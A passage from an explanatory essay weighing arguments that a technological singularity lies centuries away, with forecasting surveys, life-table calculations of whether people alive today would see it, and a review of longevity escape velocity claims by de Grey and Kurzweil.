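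Expectations could also change the date. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people or machines would decide not to continue. If governments expected the transition to take only months, they might delay the trigger because they would have little time to correct mistakes. But when Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States wouldn't try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. In that case, fear of a fast transition could make the trigger come sooner.

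## The case for a singularity centuries away

Some writers accept that a singularity is possible but expect it to take centuries. The best known published their reasons between 2008 and 2014, years before ChatGPT, so their claims about AI describe the field as it was then. They disagree about the main obstacle, and some of their arguments are not about the date.

### A slog of centuries or millennia

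In *The Singularity Is Far*, a reply to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) granted that Kurzweil's future is compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen "if humans survive long enough". He was not convinced that it would happen before 2045 "or even 2300". If forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

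Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject. Two have little to do with the date. Other people were already writing about the singularity well, and a goal so far off may turn out to be the wrong one by the time anyone gets close to it. Another reason was the Doomsday Argument, an inference from our place in history that humanity may not have a long future. If civilisations usually grow until they exhaust their planets, most people live shortly before the end, and the singularity would never happen.

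His other two reasons do concern how far off human-level AI is. He had worked on AI as a student, including on a team of football-playing robots, and came away thinking the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He also compared human-level AI to the great unsolved problems of mathematics. Researchers still couldn't answer much easier questions that they would have to settle first, and even the best mathematicians had never been able to tell how far they were from solving such problems.

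But Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment under Aaronson's post, accused him of confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it would take a long time. Yudkowsky wrote that flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a hundred years off, and still looked that way when they were five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached by a slog of centuries with progress in every decade, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

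The comparison with mathematics now looks odd because AI has improved so quickly at the subject. In November 2026, Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI models had gone from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, believes he has proved another of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of the company's chatbot. Nobody has verified that proof yet. Even so, a guess of "centuries or millennia" now looks far too long for much of what Aaronson meant by human-level AI.

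He has at least changed what he does about it. In 2022 he joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to work on AI safety, which he had once been content to leave to a few other people.

### The brain as a bottleneck

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote that a singularity "might one day occur" but would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). They thought faster computers wouldn't be enough, because somebody would also have to write the software, which would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

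AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into three possible routes to that software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Running a copy of a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave as well as a good scan, and AI research seemed far from its goal and showed no sign of exponential progress.

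Allen and Greaves expected progress to be slow because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves wrote that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as we learn more.

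To infer a distant date from the complexity brake, we also need to know how much work remains and how fast research effort is growing. Suppose each new level of understanding takes twice as much work as the last, and the first takes ten years with today's research effort.

| Levels of understanding needed | Time if effort stays constant | Time if effort doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 years | about 25 years |
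| 5 | 310 years | about 45 years |
| 8 | 2,550 years | about 75 years |

With constant effort, going from three levels to eight moves the date from this century to the fifth millennium. With growing effort, all three dates fall within about a lifetime. AI Impacts made a similar criticism without a calculation, noting that Allen and Greaves called progress slow and the distance great but measured neither. That makes it hard to tell whether research would fall short of a particular point by a particular date.

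Other critics disputed that understanding has to come first. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning technology lets us model and simulate systems we don't understand. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book, since Allen cited only an essay from 2001.

Cannon was right that understanding needn't come first, although brain scanning was not the method that worked. Engineers built language models by training large networks on huge amounts of text, without a deep theory of human cognition. This was a version of the third route, which Allen and Greaves had considered as unpromising as the other two. Allen died in 2018, before most of this work. Allen and Greaves's forecast is still unresolved, because it was about a singularity by 2045, not just capable machines.

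Writers still use the complexity brake, although the argument about the brain has faded. In 2026 the essay *Lossy self-improvement* applied it to AI systems that help to build their successors, predicting that adding computing power and AI agents will bring more friction and repetition. The brake's defenders now mainly expect it to lengthen the transition, rather than to delay the trigger date as was expected in 2011.

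Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, also thought science would have to explain the brain first. In his 2012 *Scientific American* column, "In the Year 9595", he wrote that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". Biologists had mapped the whole nervous system of a roundworm, but the neuroscientist Christof Koch said they were clueless about how the worm "thinks". Shermer inferred that explaining a human mind and reproducing it in a computer must be a very long way off.

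Shermer's main example was Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He asked its chief designer whether Watson knew that it had won, and the designer replied that it did, because he had told it. Shermer thought this was very different from feeling triumphant. He was right, but a machine doesn't have to feel triumphant to do research or design a better machine. AI has since become far more capable than Watson, though no one has settled whether it feels anything. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that we don't know whether AI models are conscious.

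### Naam's missing incentives

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam taught at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution, so people assumed that he expected a singularity in his lifetime. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), he explained why he didn't, writing that he fully believed digital minds were possible but saw no singularity "for quite a long time to come".

He thought that very little work was going into "strong AI", meaning machines that truly think and feel, because nobody had a reason to build them. Few people want a self-driving car that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. A sentient machine would also raise ethical problems, such as whether turning it off counts as murder, and he expected investors and universities to avoid these. He wrote that people would instead want an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions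 without being sentient.

Naam was right about the secretary, but companies still had a large commercial reason to work on general intelligence, because assistants that can follow almost any instruction turned out to require AI with very broad abilities. He wrongly assumed that general reasoning and sentience would come together, so that a lack of demand for sentience would hold back general reasoning.

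Naam also considered uploading, which means copying a person's brain into a computer. His essay shows how much a date can depend on which obstacle a forecaster considers. An IBM supercomputer had simulated 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's brain, at one six-hundredth of natural speed. Computers were becoming about a hundred times faster every ten years. Naam calculated that if this trend continued, a machine able to simulate a human brain at full speed should be on sale by 2035–2040.

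But the machine would also need a map of the brain. The best harmless scanners could resolve nothing smaller than a clump of about 10,000 neurons, and Naam saw no sign that, at their rate of improvement, they would resolve single synapses within the next century, or even the next few. Electron microscopes could already show synapses, but only by slicing up the brain. So the hardware might take a couple of decades, but a scan that left the patient alive could possibly take centuries. Naam wasn't sure that a map would be enough, because the simulation left out glial cells (which outnumber neurons and affect thinking) and the receptors through which drugs such as caffeine work.

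Naam's most influential argument is that self-improvement would slow down, because designing a more intelligent mind becomes disproportionately harder as intelligence rises. Suppose the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and an AI is twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. It can then solve a design problem twice as hard as the team could, but the mind it designs is only √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is 19%, and the gains keep shrinking, so intelligence levels off at twice the original AI's.

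Naam's example extends to other powers of N. If the difficulty grows as N^p, each gain factor is the previous one raised to the power 1/p, and the total gain is 2^(1/(p − 1)).

| Difficulty grows as | First gain | Second gain | Total gain over all generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 100% | no limit |
| N^1.1 | 88% | 77% | about 1,000-fold |
| N^1.5 | 59% | 36% | 4-fold |
| N² | 41% | 19% | 2-fold |
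| N³ | 26% | 8% | 1.4-fold |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. The table supports him. At N^1.1, which is close to linear, the gains eventually die out, but only after a thousandfold improvement, which most people would call an explosion. The calculation also assumes that each AI has the same hardware and the same number of helpers as its predecessor.

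The argument about difficulty supports the view that a singularity, at least in the form of an intelligence explosion, will never happen, and Naam's points about incentives and scanning support the view that it won't happen soon. None of these arguments specifically supports a singularity centuries away.

Naam has since come to argue mainly about speed. In a guest post of September 2026, which Noahpinion summarises, he argued that an intelligence explosion is still not imminent. He wrote that AI could automate only short stretches of AI research, and that because of diminishing returns, faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. He had already argued from diminishing returns in 2014, but the claim that companies have no incentive to try is no longer plausible. The research organisation METR disagrees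 with him about the acceleration. It guesses that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, though outsiders can't check this because much of the data is private.

William Hertling, another novelist, thought the singularity was closer than Naam believed, but he did not claim to know that Naam was wrong. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows well. If five such quantities might each be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of more than 200 in either direction. That much uncertainty makes it hard to be confident that the singularity is either near or centuries away.

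### Several centuries ahead, in fiction

Fiction about a distant singularity shows how people use the word, though it isn't evidence of when one will happen. Orion's Arm is an online project whose members write stories set in a shared far future. In *Close Singularity?*, posted on the project's forum, Mazanec (2024) noted that its "First Singularity" lies several centuries ahead and asked what members would do if superintelligence arrived within a decade or two. One replied that the group writes fiction and isn't trying to predict anything. Another doubted it would happen so soon, but said they would rewrite the setting if it did, as they always do when real events overtake it.

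Nobody in the discussion argued that an event several centuries away couldn't be a singularity. Vinge would have found the setting hard to believe, because he thought stories about ordinary humans running even an interplanetary empire had become implausible. But his objection was to the timing, and he would have easily understood what the event was.

### Should nearness be part of the idea?

There is still a reasonable case for including nearness in the definition. Without a date, the claim that there will be a singularity may be close to trivial. Aaronson and Naam both accept that machines smarter than humans are possible, and given unlimited time, people will probably build whatever is possible unless they die out or decide not to. Kurzweil and his critics can therefore agree on the undated claim. Since they still disagree, it might seem that nearness must be part of their dispute.

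An undated forecast also can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can always answer "not yet". deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, complains that nobody has established clear criteria for identifying when or how a singularity would occur. A participant in an online discussion, *Can AI going FOOM be "surprised" and revised*, asks whether we just have to wait if a prediction doesn't need a timeframe, and at what point we should turn to other problems. The participant also asks how we can revise our estimate of a risk if we can't tell when it has stopped being imminent.

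Such a forecast also gives a government no reason to act this year. Nielsen added his 100-year limit for a similar purpose. He wanted to work out what probabilities a reasonable person could assign to the claim, so he had to make it definite enough to have a probability.

Most people who use the word today seem to mean something imminent. The Dish described Kurzweil's singularity as "just around the corner", and Fair Observer reports that Elon Musk called 2026 "the year of Singularity". Someone who has only heard the word used this way will naturally assume that nearness is part of its meaning.

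People may associate the singularity with nearness, but that doesn't make nearness part of the word's meaning. People also associate elections with posters, and an election without posters is still an election. If nearness were part of the meaning, Aaronson's title, *The Singularity Is Far*, would contradict itself, and Kurzweil's, *The Singularity Is Near*, would be redundant. When a commenter objected to the word because exponential growth never reaches infinity, Aaronson replied that he was "willing to accept the terminology" and thought Kurzweil was wrong on substance because he was too optimistic about technology.

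The charge of triviality is harder to answer, and the answer depends on which undated claim we mean. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future, so they count "if A, then B" as a valid prediction. One of their examples is that if somebody builds a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment.

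The main claim about the singularity has the same form. If superhuman minds come to exist, progress will speed up until unaided humans can't follow it. The claim would be false if such minds existed for decades while science continued at its old pace, no matter when they arrived.

Evidence can already count against the conditional claim, even though nobody ever gave it a date. In September 2026 Noahpinion declared that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans in all areas) is "certainly here", and yet "the world remains much the same". Many people would dispute that AGI is here. But if it is, and the world stays much the same for another twenty years, the conditional claim will be hard to defend.

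This reply doesn't save the bare claim that a singularity will happen some day, because the critics are right that no observation could refute it and that it gives us nothing to act on. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with Naam, the futurist George Dvorsky relied on something close to that claim. They agreed that the word "singularity" had become too vague, and Dvorsky wanted to discuss only whether the technology was feasible. It might take decades, he wrote, "or centuries from now — whatever — timelines don't really matter". But timelines do matter to anyone deciding how much to spend this year on preventing a disaster.

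Planners can estimate the date separately from the definition, though. Aaronson compared people who work on the singularity to people who worry about asteroid collisions. The term "asteroid collision" doesn't imply that one will happen soon. Astronomers describe what an impact of a given size would do, estimate how likely one is in the next century, and combine the two to decide how much effort the problem deserves. The same method works for the singularity, although the probabilities are much less certain.

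### Prophets and their own lifetimes

Shermer distrusted near dates for a broader reason. He wrote that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off whenever a soothsayer predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen in their own lifetime. He appealed to the Copernican principle, the assumption that our position is not special, and wished that for once a futurist would name the year 2525 or 7510.

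The principle is a reason to start with a low probability, since most generations don't live through the biggest event in history, but it isn't a reason to ignore evidence. A physicist who dismissed the atomic bomb in 1944 because such things never happen in one's own lifetime would have been proved wrong a year later. Shermer also doesn't mention that his own estimate is convenient, since anyone who predicts an event centuries away will not be alive to answer for the prediction if the date passes without it.

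His suspicion resembles the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly formulated in 2007 and named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. In the version that Armstrong and Sotala tested, AI experts predict that AI will arrive towards the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the middle of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and used his judgement for vague phrases such as "during this century". For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die, and they compared that date with the one predicted for human-level AI.

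Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Without any such law, we'd expect a similar share, about 17%, if predictions were spread evenly from thirty years before the forecaster's death to thirty years after it. AI Impacts later also concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

This result does not fully answer Shermer. He was suspicious of any date within the prophet's lifetime, not only one in its last few years. He was also thinking of people who hope the singularity will make them immortal, whereas Armstrong and Sotala counted everyone for whom they had the dates, including people with no such hope.

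Forecasters also tend to put human-level AI about twenty years ahead, whenever they are writing. That is twice the distance in Shermer's joke that the singularity is ten years away and always will be. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) lay 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI had a similar spread. Forecasters may favor twenty years because it is close enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

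Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and many people have repeated the claim. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2016) pointed out that their data didn't record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column about how each forecaster had arrived at a date, and both agreed that the finding was wrong. The error doesn't affect the total of 34.

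A forecast of twenty years is therefore weak evidence by itself, because people have been making it since the early days of computing. But only seven of the 95 predictions in the same data were for after 2100. Perhaps few people believed in such distant dates, or perhaps those who did saw no point in naming a year. Aaronson said he would name one only "at gunpoint".

### How much probability lies after 2100

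Surveys avoid part of this problem because they ask people who would never have volunteered a date. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that most of the panel gave a median chance of 80% that AGI will exist before 2100. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, which had to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

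The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI before 2050, a 40% chance between 2050 and 2100, and a 20% chance after 2100 or never, though medians from different questions don't combine exactly. The date with even odds is therefore somewhat later than 2050. The final 20% covers views ranging from Aaronson's in 2008 to the belief that AGI is impossible.

An older survey produced very different dates depending on the question. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that they gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, they gave an even-odds date of 2116, which puts more than half of the probability after 2100. An occupation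 is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together, but they were 69 years apart.

Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, which gave 2060 and 2164. People who run AI companies now often expect something much sooner. Common Dreams reports that in November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what humanity does over the next year will matter greatly. He knows more than most survey respondents about what his company is building, but he is also one of a small group who chose to bet their careers on it.

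Both surveys asked about human-level AI, which is at most the trigger for a singularity, and not about the singularity itself. Someone who accepts the 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and thinks AGI would have an even chance of transforming the world beyond recognition by then, should put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at 40%. That leaves 60% for later or never. Someone convinced by Naam's argument about diminishing returns could expect AGI next year and still put the chance of "never" above 60%.

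## Whether people alive today would live to see it

Most people now alive would live to see a singularity in 2045, but one in the year 2600 would come centuries after the last of them had died, unless medicine improves far faster than it does now. For dates in between, the chance that a particular person will see it can differ greatly from the chance that most people will, or that anyone will.

### Survival at today's death rates

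A life table lists how many of an imaginary group of 100,000 babies are still alive at each age. In *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), 93,763 reach 50 and 79,429 reach 69. A 50-year-old therefore has a chance of 79,429/93,763, or 84.7%, of living another 19 years. The same division gives the rest of these figures.

| Age in 2026 | Alive in 2045 | Alive in 2075 | Alive in 2126 |
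|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 94.1% | 2.1% |
| 30 | 96.0% | 62.8% | about 0 |
| 50 | 84.7% | 3.3% | about 0 |
| 70 | 37.7% | about 0 | about 0 |

The published table stops at age 100, but the values for older ages must be close to zero. A person who is 70 today would be 119 in 2075, and the oldest verified person, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122, according to *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*.

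These are averages for the whole American population. A 50-year-old woman has an 88% chance of reaching 2045, and a man of the same age has an 81% chance. Among people who reach 50, 92% of non-Hispanic Asian Americans live to 70, compared with 70% of American Indians and Alaska Natives.

People could also live to see the singularity start but not finish. If superhuman intelligence arrives in 2045 and the transition takes 30 years, a 30-year-old today has a 96% chance of living to see it arrive but only a 63% chance of living to see the transformed world.

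To estimate how long most people now alive will live, suppose that everybody in the world faced American death rates and that the number of births had been constant for a century. The share still alive after 19 years, in 2045, is then the total years that the life table's group lives beyond age 19, divided by all the years it lives, which comes to 76%. The share drops below half in about 2066 and is 39% in 2075. The real world population is younger than the one assumed here, which would make the halfway date later, but many countries have higher death rates, which would make it earlier.

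In 2126 the share is only 0.06%, but that is still about five million of today's 8.3 billion people. If half of them died each year from then on, the last would die around 2148, which is also when a baby born in 2026 would reach Calment's age. So even with no medical progress, most people alive today would live to see a singularity in 2060, and a few would probably live to see one in 2140.

### Adding ordinary medical progress

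The life table from Arias and colleagues is too pessimistic because it assumes no medical progress. It is a period table, which applies the death rates of a single year to a whole lifetime, so it assumes that a baby born in 2026 will still have the medicine of 2024 at age 90. A cohort table, which follows a real generation from birth to death, would be more realistic, but nobody can complete one for people who are still alive without forecasting when they will die.

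Letting every death rate in the table fall by a fixed percentage each year gives a rough estimate of how much progress would matter.

| Person and date | No progress | Rates fall 1% a year | Rates fall 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn, to 2126 | 2% | 21% | 52% |
| 30-year-old, to 2075 | 63% | 72% | 80% |
| 50-year-old, to 2075 | 3% | 10% | 21% |

Steady progress makes a great difference to newborns, because it has a century to build up before they are old. It does much less for people already middle-aged. Even at 2% a year, nearly everyone now alive would be dead long before 2200.

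### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows the date of the singularity, so a person's overall chance of seeing it is a weighted sum. For each possible date, multiply the probability that the singularity comes then by the chance of still being alive, and add the results:

chance of seeing it = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(alive in year t)

The next table combines the survival chances without medical progress with two invented sets of probabilities. The earlier set gives 40% to 2045, 40% to 2075 and 20% to 2126, which roughly matches experts' answers about human-level AI in the 2026 survey. The later set gives 10%, 20% and 70% to the same years.

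| Age in 2026 | Earlier set | Later set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 30% |
| 30 | 64% | 22% |
| 50 | 35% | 9% |
| 70 | 15% | 4% |

A single "best guess" date can't replace this sum. Suppose a 50-year-old thinks the singularity is equally likely to come in 2045 and in 2126. Her chance of living to see it is 42%, half of her 84.7% chance of surviving to 2045. If she used only the average of the two dates, about 2085, she might conclude that she has no chance, because she would be 109 by then.

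The sum also treats survival and the arrival date as independent, but they probably aren't. If technology in general advances slowly, the singularity will come later and medicine will improve more slowly.

### How fast medicine would have to improve

Some people expect medicine to do far more than lower death rates by 1% or 2% a year. To see what they are claiming, it helps to know how the risk of death rises with age. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed in 1825 that after early adulthood it grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age:

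risk at age x = A·e^(bx)

The American table still fits this fairly well. The chance of dying within a year is 0.39% at 50 and 13.8% at 90, about 35 times as high. That is an average rise of 9.3% with each year of age, so the risk doubles roughly every eight years. The rise isn't perfectly steady, averaging about 7.5% a year between 60 and 70 and 11.6% between 80 and 90.

Now suppose that medicine also lowers the death rate at every age by a fraction f each year. Next year a person will be a year older, which multiplies her risk by 1.093, but will also have better medicine, which multiplies it by 1 − f. Her risk stays the same if

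1.093 × (1 − f) = 1

which gives f = 8.5%. If death rates fall faster than that, year after year, her risk goes down as she gets older. This is longevity escape velocity, at which remaining life expectancy no longer falls with age. For people in their eighties, whose risk rises faster, the rates would have to fall by about 10% a year.

People who reached escape velocity would still die. With a constant yearly risk of death of 0.5%, about that of an American aged 53 or 54 today, the chance of surviving another century is 0.995^100, or 61%. How long people lived would therefore depend heavily on their age when their risk stopped rising. In this table, death rates at each age stay at today's levels until the year at the top of the column, and each person's risk is constant after that.

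| Age in 2026 | Alive in 2126 if risk stops rising in 2032 | In 2050 | In 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| 30 | 84% | 63% | 7% |
| 50 | 55% | 11% | about 0 |
| 70 | 5% | about 0 | about 0 |

Delaying the singularity from 2032 to 2050 makes little difference to a baby's chance of living to see it but removes most of a 50-year-old's. People alive today are even less likely to see one in 2600. If their risk of death stops rising with age in 2050, today's newborns have a 60% chance of living until 2600 and today's 30-year-olds about 5%. Those chances would be higher if improvements in medicine and safety kept lowering the risk.

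### De Grey's thousand-year-olds

The biomedical gerontologist Aubrey de Grey gave the idea its best-known early statement in *Escape Velocity* (2004), a review of a book about the economics of longer lives. De Grey complained that the book's contributors had considered only modest gains and hadn't discussed what would happen if death rates fell by more than 2% a year. He calculated that a fall of about 10% a year would make people's remaining life expectancy grow over time. He compared an ageing person to someone who has jumped off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the landing if it is weak but carries the jumper upward if it is strong enough.

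De Grey thought researchers could cure ageing in stages. He proposed repairing the damage that builds up in cells and tissues, which he sorted into seven types, instead of trying to slow it down. A first set of treatments that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give people about 20 more years. Researchers could use those years to develop a second set, which would give the same people time to wait for a third. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an essay for the website Edge, de Grey (2007) wrote that full control of ageing would almost certainly take centuries. But he thought treatments that gave middle-aged people 30 extra youthful years might come within a few decades and would have much the same effect.

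His most striking claim in 2004 was that, if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150. Gompertz's formula bears this out. If the fall began today, a 70-year-old would have a 44% chance of reaching 150 and a 32% chance of reaching 1,000. For a 90-year-old, the chances would be about 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,000. Most of the danger comes in the first few decades, and anyone who gets through those has a good chance of going on for centuries. (Nobody knows whether the formula means anything at age 900. The fall would also have to include deaths from accidents and violence, which no repair of cells can prevent.)

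The word "indefinitely" is the weak point, because each new set of treatments has to arrive in time, including treatments for kinds of damage that nobody has yet lived long enough to develop. De Grey expected the later steps to get easier, so that medicine could improve more slowly after the threshold and still keep people safe. This is possible, because someone with 50 healthy years left can wait longer for the next advance than someone with five. But it assumes that the remaining problems don't get harder faster than the available time grows.

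In 2004 he wrote that effective treatments for humans were probably at least 25 years away and could be 100. He was more optimistic about mice. With about $100 million a year in funding, he thought researchers had a high probability, within ten years, of tripling the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their normal lives. The ten years are long over, but the funding condition makes the forecast hard to judge.

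In Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009), de Grey liked "Methuselarity" as a new name for escape velocity, which he called similar to the singularity, "though subtly different". In most accounts of the singularity, progress keeps accelerating, whereas after a Methuselarity it would only have to keep up with aging. Either could therefore happen without the other.

### Kurzweil's 2032

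Ray Kurzweil expects escape velocity much sooner. MIT News quotes him as saying in October 2025 that by roughly 2032, scientific progress would give people back a full year for every year they lived. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* and Ynetnews both reported the same date in 2026. Kurzweil has a personal interest in reaching escape velocity. Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025) describes his goal as not dying at all.

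Kurzweil was 78 in 2026. According to the American life table, a man of that age has a 70% chance of living to 2032 but only a 6.5% chance of living to 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the singularity. His odds may well be better than the average man's, but he would still probably need something like longevity escape velocity to see it.

The essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* discusses this wish to live to see a great breakthrough, and notes that prolonging one's life is one way to improve the odds.

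Ray Kurzweil believes that scientific progress already gives people back about four months of life for each year they live (*Ray Kurzweil*, TIME). That gain would have to grow by about 15% a year to rise from four months in 2024 to twelve in 2032.

The figure of four months resembles a real statistic. Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy* that life expectancy across 166 countries was rising by 4.0 months a year at the end of the period 1950–2010, down from 5.9 months a year at the start. The gains were therefore slowing, while Kurzweil's argument needs them to grow. The estimate is also for life expectancy at birth, which rises a good deal when fewer babies die, and that does not extend the life of a 70-year-old.

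Rwanda shows how misleading that measure can be. *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States* reports that life expectancy there rose by an average of 1.1 years per calendar year over two decades. That rate meets the popular definition of escape velocity, a year gained for every year lived, although Rwandans had not reached escape velocity. A population's average life expectancy can rise quickly while each adult's risk of death keeps rising with age. De Grey's definition avoids this mistake because it concerns the remaining years of people already alive.

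Kurzweil's date also leaves little time for testing. A trial that follows people until they die can't show by 2032 that a treatment adds 20 years to life. He expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials on human patients, which would remove the delay if the simulations were reliable. But checking whether a simulation correctly predicts a drug's effects over 20 years requires comparing its predictions with 20 years of results from real people. Old medical records could supply some of that data for existing drugs, but not for a new kind of treatment.

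### What the death records show

Lowering all death rates by 8.5% gives each adult the risk of somebody a year younger, so it adds about a year to adult life. According to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024), life expectancy in several rich countries, including the United States, now rises by less than 0.2 years per year. This means death rates are falling by less than about 2% a year, roughly a fifth of the 8.5% a year that escape velocity requires.

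Death rates can fall much faster in a single year. *Life Expectancy Increased From 2022 to 2023, Reaching 78.4 Years* (2024) reports that the age-adjusted American death rate fell by 6.0% in one year. But much of that drop was probably a one-time recovery from the pandemic, and even 6% a year is too slow.

The figures in Healio's report come from *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging* by the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. According to the abstract reprinted by Medical Brief, improvements have slowed since 1990, and survival to 100 is unlikely ever to exceed 15% for women and 5% for men unless ageing itself can be slowed. WISH-TV's *Most of today’s children are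 unlikely to live to 100, study says* puts the chance of reaching 100 for children born in these places in 2019 at 5.1% for girls and 1.8% for boys. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that the chances are highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8% for girls and 4.4% for boys.

Peter Attia, a physician who writes about longevity, describes a thought experiment from the paper. For Japanese women to have a life expectancy of 110, about 70% of them would have to reach 100 and about 6% would have to reach 150. This shows how large a change radical life extension would be, but not that it is impossible, since people like de Grey are proposing a change of exactly that kind.

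*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) looked at real generations instead of single years. It used data from 23 rich countries and six forecasting methods to complete the life tables of people born between 1939 and 2000. In the record-holding country for each birth year, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would have had a life expectancy of 100. Instead, the six methods predicted gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37% to 52%, and none predicted a life expectancy of 100 for any of the generations studied.

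To check whether their methods were too pessimistic, Andrade and colleagues tried five of them on people born from 1919 to 1938, whose lifespans they already knew. Some underestimated them. For the record-holding countries, the error equaled 13% to 79% of the predicted shortfall, depending on the method, so it could explain only part of the slowdown. When they also doubled the predicted improvement in Swiss death rates, the gain in lifespan rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the earlier Swiss generations.

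In their breakdown by age, more than half of the Swiss slowdown came from children under five, because so few now die that little is left to gain. The contribution from lower death rates after 60 hardly changed, from 0.11 years of the old gain to an expected 0.09 years of the new one. Escape velocity depends on death rates in later life, where progress was slow even when life expectancy was rising quickly. The rapid rise in life expectancy during the twentieth century was therefore never good evidence that escape velocity was approaching, and the recent slowdown is only weak evidence against it.

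Neither study can rule out a new kind of medicine, because both extrapolate from the results of existing medicine. In Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky's team makes an exception for technologies that address ageing itself, and Andrade and colleagues say their findings aren't evidence for or against a biological limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a study from January 2026, points out that many people in the 1960s also thought the big gains were over, until better prevention and treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. It also notes that parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still making progress. But the gains from treating heart disease fell far short of 8.5% a year sustained for decades, so another success of that size wouldn't bring escape velocity.

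### If the medicine needs superhuman AI

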